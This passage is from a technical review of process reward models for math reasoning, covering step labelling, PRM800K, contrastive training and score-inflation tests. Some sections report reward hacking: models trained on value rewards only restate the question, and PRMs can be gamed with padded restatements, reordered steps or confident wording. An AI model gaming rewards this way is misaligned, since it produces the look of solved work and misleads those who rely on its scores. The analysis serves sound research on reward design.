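Even so, Setlur and colleagues do not think that value alone is the best guide. They give an example in which one candidate step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising prefix, and another raises it by 0.20 from a less promising one. Ranking by value keeps the harmful step and drops the helpful one. They therefore add a term for progress, the value after the step minus the value before it, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. A step's score becomes

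Q + αA,

where Q is the value for the model that writes the solutions, A is the progress measured with a different completer, which they call the prover, and α sets the weight of the progress term.

In tests with Gemma models of 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on MATH, search with this score was over 8% more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome model. It also beat search by value alone.

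One prover that Setlur and colleagues try makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is any. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, this prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K, which is also the expected hard label from K rollouts. A PRM trained on hard labels therefore estimates value for a solver much stronger than the completer. As K grows, that solver succeeds from almost any prefix, and the differences between steps vanish. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a prover with K = 4 worked better than one with K = 2 or K = 32.

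The defence of value does not carry over to reinforcement learning, because a language model can safely keep a high value by restating the question. Suppose a strong prover solves a problem 95% of the time, and restating the question leaves that rate unchanged. A real attempt by the weaker model is valid 60% of the time, which raises the value to 97%, and wrong 40% of the time, which lowers it to 60%, for an average of 82%. If value is the reward, restating the question therefore earns a higher reward on average than attempting the problem. Setlur and colleagues report this outcome. When they trained models on the values of strong provers, the models only rephrased the question and did not solve it.

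Value rewards do not always fail so badly. Wang and colleagues used their hard-label PRM to train a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and raised its accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. An outcome model used in the same way reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Their completer was modest, which may have helped them avoid the problem with strong provers. But after the training, the PRM was no longer better than a majority vote at choosing among the model's answers. On 500 MATH problems, the PRM's choices were 37.3% accurate before the training, against 35.1% for a majority vote, and 41.1% accurate afterwards, against 42.3%. Wang and colleagues suggest that the PRM was no longer good enough for the improved model.

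Progress works better than value as a reward because a step that only restates earlier work makes no progress and earns 0. Setlur and colleagues trained models of 2 and 9 billion parameters with the combined score and gained more than 7% in accuracy over training with an outcome model. The best prover for both was the 2-billion-parameter model, which was weak enough that a bad step still lowered its chance of reaching the correct answer.

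A defender of value can answer the objection about restatements by switching to progress, but the objection about false steps remains. In the table above, 12 × 8 = 98 makes progress of +0.05, so a model trained on progress is rewarded for writing it. Judged by validity, both value and progress score the step too highly. Setlur and colleagues would accept that reward. They measured only the accuracy of final answers, so their results cannot show whether the reasoning became more or less sound.

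## Annotators' labels and the surplus of steps marked correct

Annotators judge the step itself, so they have no reason to accept 12 × 8 = 98 just because the solution still ends at 33. But their labels depend on what they look for, where they stop reading and which solutions they receive. Correct steps also far outnumber wrong ones in the resulting data. Some researchers blame this surplus for the high scores that PRMs give to wrong steps, but there is little evidence that it makes PRMs worse at telling correct steps from wrong ones.

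### How OpenAI labelled PRM800K

Lightman and colleagues had a version of GPT-4 write solutions to MATH problems, one step per line, and had people label the steps. The filtered dataset holds about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators knew the correct final answer but had no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one method. There were three labels:

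- A step is neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and contains only computations that are easy to verify.
- A step is positive if it meets all these conditions and also makes progress towards the solution.
- Every other step is negative.

In the invented problem about multiples of 4 and 6, annotators would label the two counts positive and would probably label the restatement and the announced check neutral. They would label the step about multiples of 24 negative, along with 12 × 8 = 98.

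The "negative" label covers more than invalid steps. OpenAI's written instructions told annotators to mark a step as bad if they needed pencil and paper to verify it, on the grounds that its author had not explained it well enough. A PRM trained on these labels therefore learns to give some true steps lower scores because they are poorly explained.

The neutral label is less clear. The definition above describes a harmless step that adds nothing, and the written instructions give restatements and encouragement as examples. But in the main text of their paper, Lightman and colleagues say that neutral indicates ambiguity, and that a step may be neutral because it is "subtly misleading". The label can therefore cover both a restatement and a step that deserves suspicion.

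Their PRM predicted a probability for each of the three labels. For their main results they counted neutral as positive, so a restatement could score as highly as a step that made progress, though this choice made little difference to Best-of-N results. Other developers can still use the labels to see which steps made progress. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025), for example, treats neutral steps as error-free but not optimal, and has a separate category for error-free steps that are also the best contribution to the solution.

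Labels for progress may be less reliable than labels for correctness. *PRO-Step* (2026) gives some evidence from another field, language models that answer questions by searching documents. It compares step labels from one language model with those from a stronger one, using κ, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. The two sets of labels had a κ of 0.82 on steps that give an answer but only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the labeller had to decide whether the step added "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up a tenth of the sample, and both labellers were models, so the result is only suggestive for people labelling mathematics.

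### Stopping at the first error

In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators rated several alternatives for each step. If they rated all of them negative, they could write their own step and continue. Lightman and colleagues found that solutions often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps. In the second phase, they had GPT-4 write whole solutions in advance, and annotators stopped at the first negative step.

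They stopped labeling at the first mistake for two reasons. It simplified the comparison with outcome reward models, since both kinds of training data then show that a flawed solution contains a mistake, and the step labels also show where. It also kept labeling costs down, because finding the first mistake is enough to establish that a solution is wrong.

The rule leaves the PRM without guidance on steps after an error. Suppose a solution mistakenly subtracts the multiples of 24 and continues, "25 + 16 − 4 = 37, so the answer is 37." The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is wrong. An annotator would have stopped one line earlier, so the second phase of PRM800K contains almost no labels for lines like this. A PRM might score such a line highly for its arithmetic or poorly for its answer.

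This hardly matters if the PRM has already given the step about multiples of 24 a low score, because the minimum or product of the step scores will be low whatever the later scores are. If the PRM gave that step a high score, only low scores on later steps can bring the solution's score down. But nearly every step in its training data followed steps that annotators had accepted, so it had few examples from which to learn that a prefix can already be wrong.

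*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) avoids this gap with a different labelling rule. Its annotators also marked only the first major mistake, but each step's label recorded whether the steps *so far* were correct. Under that rule, the line ending in 37 is wrong because an earlier line was wrong.

Later developers mostly followed OpenAI in leaving out the steps after the first error. Zhang and colleagues did so to avoid confusing the model, and *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends PRMs to subjects outside mathematics, also discards them. ProcessBench tests only whether a model finds the first error, so it cannot show how models score later steps, but PRMBench can because it labels every step. Its solutions contain 2.1 wrong steps on average (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), so about half of its wrong steps come after another wrong step.

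Errors of omission cause a related problem. In an example from the written instructions, a solution to x² + x = 0 factors the equation, divides by x under the condition "if x is not 0", and gives −1 as the only answer. The solution has lost the root x = 0, but annotators were to mark only the final answer as bad, because no earlier line is false. A PRM that follows these labels correctly will score every line highly except the last.

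### Choosing wrong solutions that look right

Lightman and colleagues selected which solutions to label rather than sampling them at random. In each of ten rounds, they generated many solutions, ranked them with their best PRM so far, and sent annotators the highest-scoring solutions with a wrong final answer, which they called "convincing". They then retrained the PRM on all the labels collected to date.

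A solution that scores highly but ends in a wrong answer almost certainly contains a step that the PRM has overrated. The procedure therefore searches for overrated steps and has people label them as negative. The finished PRM still overrated a step in a solution to one problem about exchanging balls. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The solution counts five ways to exchange the same colour, because there are five colours. But Bob has two balls of the colour that Alice gave him, so there are ten ways.

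In a smaller experiment, where the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people, labelling convincing solutions was about 2.6 times as data-efficient as labelling random ones. Four-fifths of the selected solutions had wrong answers. When Lightman and colleagues also retrained the selecting model between rounds, the results became unstable. They could not afford to repeat the comparison at full scale.

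The selection mostly excludes solutions that reach the correct answer through a faulty step, so a PRM might learn to notice errors only when a solution is heading for a wrong answer. There was no sign of this in the previous section's comparison, where the PRM trained on PRM800K found errors on MATH problems about as often when the final answer was correct as it did overall.

### Most steps are correct, but most solutions are not

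Since annotators mainly received wrong solutions, one might expect most of the labels to be negative. Lightman and colleagues report the opposite:

| | First phase | Second phase | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that end correctly | 85.1% | 13.2% | 14.2% |
| Steps labelled correct | 58.6% | 74.1% | 73.1% |

Most of the surplus arises because annotators stop labeling a solution at its first error. If that error is in step 9, the solution contributes eight acceptable steps and one negative one. The dataset has about 10.7 labels per solution, so if each flawed solution contributed exactly one negative label, only about 8% of all labels would be negative.

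That is far below the 26.9% left over in the table, so the 73.1% probably leaves out neutral steps. *Athena* (2025) supports this reading, reporting that 76% of PRM800K's labels are good, 12% neutral and 12% bad. When neutral counts as positive, as in Lightman and colleagues' main results, about 88% of the steps are labeled correct, or about seven for every one labeled wrong.

Other label sources produce a similar surplus. *Athena*, which covers problems with images, reports that 81% of the labels in a set made from rollouts marked the step as good.

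### The case that the surplus causes overrating

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that this surplus leads PRMs to mark wrong steps as correct, and that cross-entropy, the usual training loss, makes the problem worse. They report the PRMBench scores of five models and their accuracy on correct and wrong steps. The last column below is 100% minus the accuracy on wrong steps.

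| Model | Accuracy on correct steps | Accuracy on wrong steps | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 69.3% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 78.8% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 49.1% |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26.1% |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41.8% |

Four of the five models mark too many steps correct, and the first two mark most wrong steps correct. But Agrawal and colleagues overstate the pattern when they write that existing models "consistently over-predict correct steps", because GenPRM-7B marks too few correct. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) found the same split on a different benchmark. Qwen-PRM-7B was right on 90.8% of correct steps and 42.9% of wrong ones, while Skywork-PRM-7B was right on 22.7% of correct steps and 93.0% of wrong ones.

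The false-positive rates also combine cases where a model overrates a step's validity with cases where it overrates a step's usefulness. In PRMBench, redundant and circular steps count as errors, and they make up more than a quarter of the wrong steps, according to Song and colleagues' counts.

The link to the surplus in PRM800K is indirect. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen-PRM-7B on labels from rollouts and a language model judge, not on PRM800K. GPT-4o also approves too many steps, although it is a general-purpose language model that was not trained as a PRM. *Socratic-PRMBench* reports the same tendency in every general language model it tested, so something other than a surplus in PRM training data must be able to cause it.

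### Comparing steps in pairs

The remedy that Agrawal and colleagues propose, called PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of steps instead of single steps. Each pair consists of a correct and a wrong continuation of the same prefix, with scores r⁺ and r⁻, and the training cost is

cost = −log σ(r⁺ − r⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The contrastive loss falls as the correct step's score rises further above the wrong step's. Suppose a PRM gives the correct step 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80. Cross-entropy gives the wrong step a large loss of 1.61 and pushes its score towards 0. The contrastive loss is 0.67 and pushes the two scores apart. Agrawal and colleagues consider this the better target because search and reinforcement learning depend on which step scores higher.

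However, the contrastive loss is the same when a correct step and a wrong one score 0.85 and 0.80 as when they score 0.15 and 0.10. It does not directly penalize a PRM for giving the wrong step 0.80, as long as the correct one scores higher. The loss is meant to fix bad ranking, so its usefulness depends on whether that is the problem.

About 26,000 pairs came from PRM800K. Agrawal and colleagues raised the total to about 220,000 by pairing correct steps with later steps from the same solution, treating the later steps as wrong because they came too early. They then kept only the pairs in which the PRM already scored the correct step higher, and trained in four stages, from wide score gaps to narrow ones. The main run used 132,000 pairs.

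These are the results on PRMBench, where PRMScore combines performance on correct and wrong steps:

| Training of Qwen-PRM-7B | False-positive rate | Correct steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 69.3% | 95.4% | 65.5 |
| Contrastive, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 92.4% | 67.0 |
| Contrastive in stages, 12,000 pairs | 60.6% | 92.8% | 67.3 |
| Cross-entropy, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 94.0% | 65.6 |
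| PRISM, 132,000 pairs | 47.1% | 87.3% | 68.0 |

PRISM reduced the false-positive rate by 22 points, but it also rejected more correct steps. Agrawal and colleagues count 9,109 false positives before training, which implies that about 13,100 of PRMBench's 83,456 steps are wrong. PRISM therefore caught about 2,900 more wrong steps and rejected about 5,700 more correct ones, because the benchmark has far more correct steps than wrong ones. The change may still be worthwhile if approving a wrong step does more harm than rejecting a correct one.

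### A stricter cut-off or a better ranking

A surplus of correct steps can raise a PRM's scores without making it any worse at telling steps apart. Let π be the share of correct steps in the training data, and let L be the strength of the evidence that a step is correct, meaning how much more often such a step occurs among correct steps than among wrong ones. The ideal score under cross-entropy is

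r = πL / (πL + 1 − π).

With balanced data, a step scores above 0.5 if L is greater than 1. With π = 0.88, L only has to be greater than about 0.14, so the evidence must be about seven to one against a step before the PRM rejects it. But r rises with L whatever π is, so the order of the steps stays the same, and raising the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.88 cancels the effect. Lightman and colleagues made a similar adjustment when they used their large PRM to label data. They had noticed that it slightly favoured positive labels, so they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being negative exceeded 20%.

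Further training Qwen-PRM-7B with cross-entropy on 132,000 of the matched pairs, which each contain one correct and one wrong step, reduced its false-positive rate only from 69.3% to 67.0%. This is evidence that the surplus of steps marked correct does not fully explain the false positives, though the original data may still have had an effect, because the model had already gone through its main training. *Athena* tested imbalance in another way, by repeating solutions that contain wrong steps. Repeating them twice raised Best-of-8 accuracy from 74.8% to 75.2%, and repeating them ten times gave 74.9%. Best-of-8 depends mainly on the order of the scores, so this test would miss a change that shifted all of them together.

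PRISM reduced the false-positive rate, but a stricter cut-off might have achieved much the same. For a rough estimate, suppose that, on a suitable scale, the scores of correct steps and of wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width. The centres of the curves are then 1.18 standard deviations apart for the released model and 1.21 for PRISM, so the separation has barely changed. Raising the released model's cut-off until it accepted 87.3% of correct steps would then reduce its false-positive rate to about 49%, close to PRISM's 47.1%.

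Real PRM scores need not follow bell curves. Agrawal and colleagues' plots show PRISM striking a better balance of false positives and false negatives across a range of cut-offs. That is the right kind of evidence for better ranking, but neither the plots nor their formal argument gives a summary figure for the size of the improvement. The argument assumes that contrastive training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong steps by the same amount, which guarantees fewer false positives. They justify this assumption with a plot of scores for wrong steps only. If the scores of correct steps had risen, PRISM should accept more of them at the same cut-off, but it accepts fewer.

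Results on ProcessBench give little evidence of better ranking. After three of the four training stages, PRISM found more of the errors on MATH problems (72.6% against 67.0%) but accepted fewer flawless solutions (82.0% against 91.1%). F1 on MATH barely changed, from 77.2 to 77.0. It rose slightly on GSM8K and fell on the two olympiad-level sets.

The gain on PRMBench may also come partly from PRISM's training on PRM800K, because Song and colleagues built the benchmark by altering correct solutions from that dataset. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves models trained on PRM800K out of its PRMBench comparison for this reason. The gain is also concentrated in certain categories. After the final stage, the average for redundant and circular steps had risen from 52.1 to 59.7, but the average for factual and logical soundness was 71.0, the same as at the start.

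The strongest evidence for better ranking comes from using the scores to select solutions. PRISM improved accuracy by up to 22% in guided search and up to 33% in Best-of-N. A stricter cut-off alone would not change which partial solution scores highest. Agrawal and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with each PRM. With PRISM, it solved 42.5% of GSM8K problems, against 31.2% with the released PRM, but it did slightly worse on two of the six benchmarks.

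The pairs that Agrawal and colleagues discarded could show misranking more directly. They trained on 12,000 of the original 26,000 pairs, and in every pair they used, Qwen-PRM-7B scored the correct step at least 0.1 above the wrong one. If this filter explains the whole reduction, the model scored the correct step lower than the wrong one, or less than 0.1 higher, in more than half of the original pairs. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how many pairs were of each kind. Because pairs in which the wrong step scored higher are hard to learn from, they left them out, so PRISM does not train on the clearest cases of overrating.

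Qwen-PRM-7B probably misranks some steps, and contrastive training may correct some of these errors. But neither result shows that the surplus of steps marked correct caused the misranking.

### Steps that come too early

Most of PRISM's training pairs depend on the rule that a step from later in a solution is wrong as the next step. Suppose that the solution to the invented problem has only restated the question so far. The line "25 + 16 − 8 = 33, so the answer is 33" is true and would be a good final step, but PRISM treats it as a wrong next step because the solution has not yet found the three numbers.

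This adds a standard, separate from validity and usefulness, that a step must not skip the work that leads to it. The standard has some merit, because a PRM that checks whether earlier lines support a claim should be better at catching confident but unsupported conclusions. But a PRM might learn a simpler test, such as whether a line uses a symbol that the solution has not yet introduced.

The rule also produces wrong labels. Many solutions contain steps that could come in either order. If one line counts the multiples of 4 and the next counts the multiples of 6, the second could just as well come first, but PRISM can label it wrong. Agrawal and colleagues do not report how often this happens. A PRM trained this way may also penalize a capable model for combining two easy steps, even though nothing it wrote is false.

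### A ceiling on Best-of-N

Agrawal and colleagues give a theorem to explain why false positives matter more than false negatives. Suppose that a share p of a language model's solutions to a problem are correct, and that a scorer accepts or rejects each solution. It accepts every correct solution and a share α of the wrong ones, and Best-of-N keeps one of the accepted solutions. As N grows, the chance that this solution is correct approaches

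p / (p + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the limit is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 46%. With α = 0.1, it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.07), or about 81%. Extra samples cannot raise accuracy above this limit because the ratio of correct to wrong solutions among those accepted stays the same. If the scorer accepts no wrong solutions but rejects some correct ones, accuracy still approaches 100%, but more slowly.

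Real scorers make both kinds of error, and then false negatives lower the ceiling as well. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives the general form. If the scorer accepts a share τ of correct solutions, the ceiling is

pτ / (pτ + (1 − p)α).

With p = 0.3 and α = 0.1, reducing τ from 1 to 0.5 lowers the ceiling from 81% to 68%. A method that reduces α therefore raises the ceiling only if it reduces τ by a smaller proportion.

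The α in these formulas is a rate per solution, so the 69.3% and 47.1% from PRMBench, which are rates per step, can't be used for it without further assumptions. Suppose each solution has ten steps, a wrong solution has one wrong step, the scorer rejects a solution if the PRM rejects any step, and the PRM's errors are independent. The released model then accepts 62% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 37% for p = 0.3. PRISM accepts 26% of correct solutions and 14% of wrong ones, which gives a ceiling of 44%. With only eight samples, PRISM would reject all of them about 22% of the time. If the scorer then picks one at random, PRISM's advantage shrinks from about seven points to between three and four.

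The theorem also assumes a yes-or-no scorer, but *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* points out that Best-of-N normally keeps the solution with the highest score. The limit then depends on which solutions get the very highest scores, not on how many exceed a cut-off. A PRM might score 69% of wrong solutions above 0.5 but give only correct ones more than 0.99, and its accuracy would then approach 100%. Another might approve very few wrong solutions but give one of them the top score, and more sampling would lower its accuracy. The theorem explains why false positives can reduce accuracy, but it does not predict the accuracy of a PRM with graded scores.

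### Do annotators favour style?

Agrawal and colleagues write that PRMs trained on imbalanced and noisy labels reward fluency more than correctness, but they do not measure fluency or test whether annotators prefer it. Neither do Lightman and colleagues, although they checked annotators against steps that researchers had marked. To qualify, an annotator had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions. That threshold allows many errors, but the test does not show whether annotators make more of them when a wrong step is well written.

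Other studies of annotation show that people miss errors, but not that good prose is the cause, since annotators may simply be tired. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), two experts labelled examples independently and then discussed their disagreements. Of the labels they changed, 69.3% went from 1 to 0, which the study attributes to contradictions that one expert had overlooked. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* had two people label a fifth of its solutions, and removed about 20% of its data because of poor agreement or ambiguous problems.

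In the closest thing to a test, however, confidence did not seem to make errors harder to notice. PRMBench includes ordinary false statements and false statements made with great confidence, and Song and colleagues report that people scored 84.8 on the ordinary ones and 86.1 on the confident ones. But the two categories contain different errors, so a real effect of wording could be hidden if the confident errors were otherwise easier to find.

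Choosing convincing solutions for annotation could either reduce or increase the PRM's tendency to score wrong steps too highly. Annotators see many fluent wrong steps, and each one they catch gives the PRM a training example of fluent writing that is incorrect. But if the steps that fool people are also the ones that PRMs overscore, the errors that annotators miss will be among the most convincing, and those enter the data as correct.

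The written instructions favour clear presentation in one respect, because a true step counts as bad if it is hard to verify. Positive steps are therefore well explained more often than true steps in general. But this rule doesn't explain why annotators would mark a wrong step as positive. To test whether style has that effect, researchers would have to give annotators the same wrong step in plain and polished wording and compare the labels. None of these studies did so, and the claim that annotators favour style when they label steps remains an assumption.

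## Restatements and other steps that add nothing

Developers who count neutral labels as positive train their PRM to score a restatement as highly as a step that advances the solution. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the score is supposed to measure. But some PRMs also give a solution a higher overall score when someone pads it with restatements, which is harder to defend.

### Four kinds of empty step

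An empty step brings the solution no closer to the answer. The invented problem about multiples of 4 and 6 illustrates each kind. Suppose the solution already includes the two counts, 25 and 16, but not yet the overlap.

| Kind of step | Example | True | Follows from the problem and earlier steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement of the problem | "We want the numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 4 or by 6." | yes | yes |
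| Repeated result | "So there are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6." | yes | yes |
| Trivial true remark | "Every multiple of 4 is an even number." | yes | yes |
| Circular step | "The two counts share 8 numbers, because 25 + 16 − 33 = 8." | yes | no |

The circular step uses the final answer, 33, to find the overlap, but the solution needs that overlap to reach 33. The step's arithmetic is right, but the step is invalid because nothing before it establishes 33. A high score for it is a mistake even if the PRM measures only validity. PRMBench counts both redundant and circular steps as errors, although a redundant step can be valid.

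A restatement can also be invalid if it repeats a mistake. Suppose an earlier step wrongly counted 17 multiples of 6. The line "So there are 17 multiples of 6" agrees with that step but is false. A PRM that checked only whether each line agrees with earlier lines would overrate it. Training data gives little guidance here, because many datasets label steps only up to the first error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defends that convention on the grounds that a step's correctness may become ambiguous after the first error.

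### Does an empty step deserve a high score?

A faithful restatement of a correct result is valid, which is the argument for giving it a high score. But the restatement is true exactly when the original result is true, so the two lines should score about the same. If the line that derives the two counts gets 0.70 and the line that repeats them gets 0.95, the first score may be lower because the PRM gave a low rating to the working, which the second line leaves out. Otherwise, one of the two scores is wrong.

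This argument also assumes that PRMs are supposed to measure validity. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* defines the score that way, but *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines it as the value of the prefix, which a restatement doesn't change. Under either definition, a step doesn't score lower for adding nothing.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a book-length introduction, defines a PRM more loosely, as a model that estimates whether a step is "useful or correct". A restatement is correct but not useful, so this definition leaves its score unclear. The formula that follows uses only the probability that the step is correct.

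A third argument is that restatements help a language model keep track of its work, even though they contain no new information. The model chooses each word based on the text before it, so repeating an intermediate result just before using it might prevent a mistake. Researchers could test this by removing restatements and measuring how often the completer still reaches the answer.

Setlur and colleagues accept that models may need trivial steps, but object to scores that give "unmerited bonuses to trivial actions". These views are compatible because a training method can allow a step without rewarding it. Scoring progress does this by giving a restatement credit only if it prevents mistakes.

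*ATTNPO* (2026) uses a different signal: attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier text when it writes the next word. It measures how much attention each step receives from the final part of the response. If a step receives less than a baseline, which depends on the average attention and the difficulty of the problem, *ATTNPO* treats it as redundant and reduces its credit, but only in responses that training would otherwise reinforce. A correct step can therefore lose credit without being marked wrong, and a restatement can keep its credit if it receives enough attention. Attention is only a rough guide, though, because a model can attend to a sentence that has no effect on what it writes.

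A high score for a faithful restatement can be right if the score measures whether the step is valid, but it is harder to defend when it makes the whole solution look more likely to be correct.

### Padding finished solutions

*EST-PRM*, a preprint by Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), is the most direct test of whole solutions. It compares PRM scores before and after edits that should leave a solution's correctness unchanged.

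Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write five solutions to each of 1,000 problems (400 from GSM8K, 400 from MATH and 200 from PRMBench). The same model then corrupted half of the solutions by putting a subtle error in one step near the middle and continuing from it to a wrong answer. The researchers checked 200 of the corrupted solutions by hand and found that 98% kept the original style. After they removed unreadable solutions and invalid edits, 4,687 remained. A program labelled each one correct or wrong by its final answer.

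They made three kinds of edit:

- They inserted restatements or announced checks from a small set of templates, such as "To summarise the progress so far", followed by a paraphrase.
- They reordered steps that did not depend on each other.
- They began each step with a confidence marker, such as "Clearly" or "By definition".

Some of the inserted sentences contained very little information. In one example, a solution calculates *a* = 6, and the next line states that *a* is now defined, without repeating the value.

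Five PRMs with about 7 or 8 billion parameters scored the solutions. As a control, Shihab and colleagues prompted an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to act as a critic, giving 1 if every step was correct and 0 if any step was flawed. They used two main measures:

- The correlation loss is the correlation between score and correctness before the edit, minus the correlation after it. A positive loss means that the scores separate correct solutions from wrong ones less well.
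- The inflation rate is the share of solutions whose score rises by more than 10% of its original value.

These are the results for inserted restatements and checks:

| Model | Correlation before | Correlation loss | Inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | 22.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | 0.089 | 47.6% |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | 1.9% |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-8B | 0.412 | 0.048 | 11.8% |
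| DeepSeek-Math-7B-PRM | 0.395 | 0.093 | 38.8% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | not reported |

Zhang and colleagues' Qwen2.5-Math-PRM had the highest correlation with correctness before the edit and the highest inflation rate after it. Math-Shepherd's correlation fell the most, by about a third. But its average score also fell slightly, by 0.027, so decreases in some solutions' scores must have outweighed increases in others.

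Math-Shepherd's loss from restatements and announced checks was about ten times as large as its loss of 0.012 when Shihab and colleagues inserted neutral filler instead, so added text alone does not explain the larger loss. They call the 0.012 loss statistically insignificant, but the margin of 0.005 that they give would exclude zero if it is a 95% interval like the others.

### When a restatement raises an average

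Shihab and colleagues scored every solution by the mean of its step scores. Suppose that a solution has k steps with a mean score of r, and someone inserts m steps with a mean score of s. If the original steps keep their scores, the new mean is

(kr + ms) / (k + m),

and subtracting r gives the change:

change = m/(k + m) × (s − r).

When a solution's score is the mean of its step scores, inserting steps raises it exactly when the inserted steps average higher than the original ones. For example, suppose five steps average 0.70 and two added restatements score 0.95 each. The mean rises by 2/7 × 0.25, or about 0.07, to about 0.77. The padded solution would then score higher than an unpadded one that averages 0.75.

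That is a rise of 10.2%, just enough to count towards the inflation rate. If two steps are inserted into a five-step solution that already averages more than about 0.74, the average cannot rise enough to count, even if both insertions score 1. High-scoring solutions therefore almost never count, and the inflation rate mostly reflects solutions that the PRM scored lower.

The fraction m/(k + m) also explains why padding matters more in short solutions. Two inserted steps make up a third of a solution that originally had four steps, but a sixth of one that had ten. Shihab and colleagues found a stronger effect on GSM8K, where solutions are shorter. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's correlation loss was 0.108 on that dataset, compared with 0.089 overall.

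The assumption that the original steps keep their scores is doubtful, because a PRM reads the whole prefix. A restatement inserted after step 2 becomes part of the prefix for step 3 and every later step, and can change their scores. If the original steps' scores rise by d on average, the change has a second term:

change = m/(k + m) × (s − r) + k/(k + m) × d.

Suppose instead that the two restatements in the example above score only 0.70, the same as the original average, but the five original steps rise by 0.10 on average. The new mean is again about 0.77, so the padding raises the solution's score by the same amount even though the restatements are not overrated. Shihab and colleagues report scores for whole solutions, so their results do not show which of the two effects caused the inflation.

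Mean scoring causes a bigger problem for the inflation rate, because even a PRM that scored every step correctly could have a high rate. Suppose such a PRM gives each valid step 1 and each invalid step 0. If a five-step solution goes wrong at step 3 and never recovers, its mean is 0.40. Inserting one true restatement after step 1 and another after step 2 adds two steps that deserve a 1, so the mean rises by 43%, to 4/7 or about 0.57, although every step score is right. Adding true restatements to a flawless solution leaves its mean at 1.

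Since Shihab and colleagues corrupted about half of their solutions, an ideal PRM could in principle reach an inflation rate of about 50%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM's 47.6% is therefore weak evidence that it scores restatements too highly. Separate rates for correct and wrong solutions would help, but *EST-PRM* does not report them. The figure does show that averaging the step scores makes it easy to hide an error among harmless lines.

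The drop in correlation is better evidence. If the restatements scored the same in every solution, and all the solutions had the same length, padding would shrink the gaps between scores in the same proportion and leave the correlation unchanged. A drop therefore means that the effect of padding varied between solutions in a way that made correct and wrong ones harder to tell apart by score, though differences in length may explain some of this.

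None of the five PRMs requires mean scoring. Math-Shepherd, for instance, uses the lowest step score as the solution's score. Under that rule, a restatement can raise a solution's score only by raising the scores of later steps. The inflation rates therefore apply to these PRMs when someone averages their step scores.

### Why some models do not reward padding

Math-Shepherd's scores fell slightly on average, and Shihab and colleagues conclude that it scores restatements a little below the other steps. That may be true on average but cannot be true of every solution, because 22.4% of the scores rose by more than 10%.

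Training labels may explain part of the difference between models. With rollout labels, even true restatements get low labels once a solution has gone wrong and the completer can no longer recover. A judge that checks each step should label a true restatement correct even after the solution has gone wrong. Math-Shepherd and RLHFlow-PRM were trained on rollout labels and had inflation rates of 22.4% and 1.9%. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, whose developers also used a judge, had a rate of 47.6%. These rates fit the explanation, but the three models also differ in other ways.

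RLHFlow-PRM's inflation rate was below 3% for all three edits, but this does not necessarily mean that it scores solutions well. Its correlation with correctness was only 0.100 to begin with, so it barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones. Its average scores may move very little, or may already be too close to 1 to rise by 10%.

The critic's correlation barely fell, but it had an advantage in this test. It gave one verdict on the whole solution, so there were no step scores to average, and a true restatement was no reason for the verdict to change. Shihab and colleagues warn against concluding that prompted critics are generally better than PRMs.

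### Reordered steps and confidence markers

The other two edits add no empty steps, but they help to show whether restatements are a special weakness.

| Model | Reordering: correlation loss | Reordering: inflation rate | Confidence markers: correlation loss | Confidence markers: inflation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.152 | 32.8% | 0.011 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.035 | 21.5% | 0.015 | 13.9% |
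| RLHFlow-PRM | −0.014 | 1.4% | 0.002 | 2.8% |
| Skywork-PRM | 0.115 | 30.2% | 0.020 | 9.5% |
| DeepSeek-PRM | 0.049 | 15.1% | 0.010 | 8.1% |
| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.014 | not reported | 0.006 | not reported |

Reordering affected Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM more than restatements did, while restatements had the larger effect on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM and DeepSeek-PRM. Confidence markers had the smallest effect on correlation in all six models.

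Shihab and colleagues explain the effect of reordering as random noise. If reordering adds noise that is unrelated to correctness, the correlation shrinks by the factor

σ / √(σ² + τ²),

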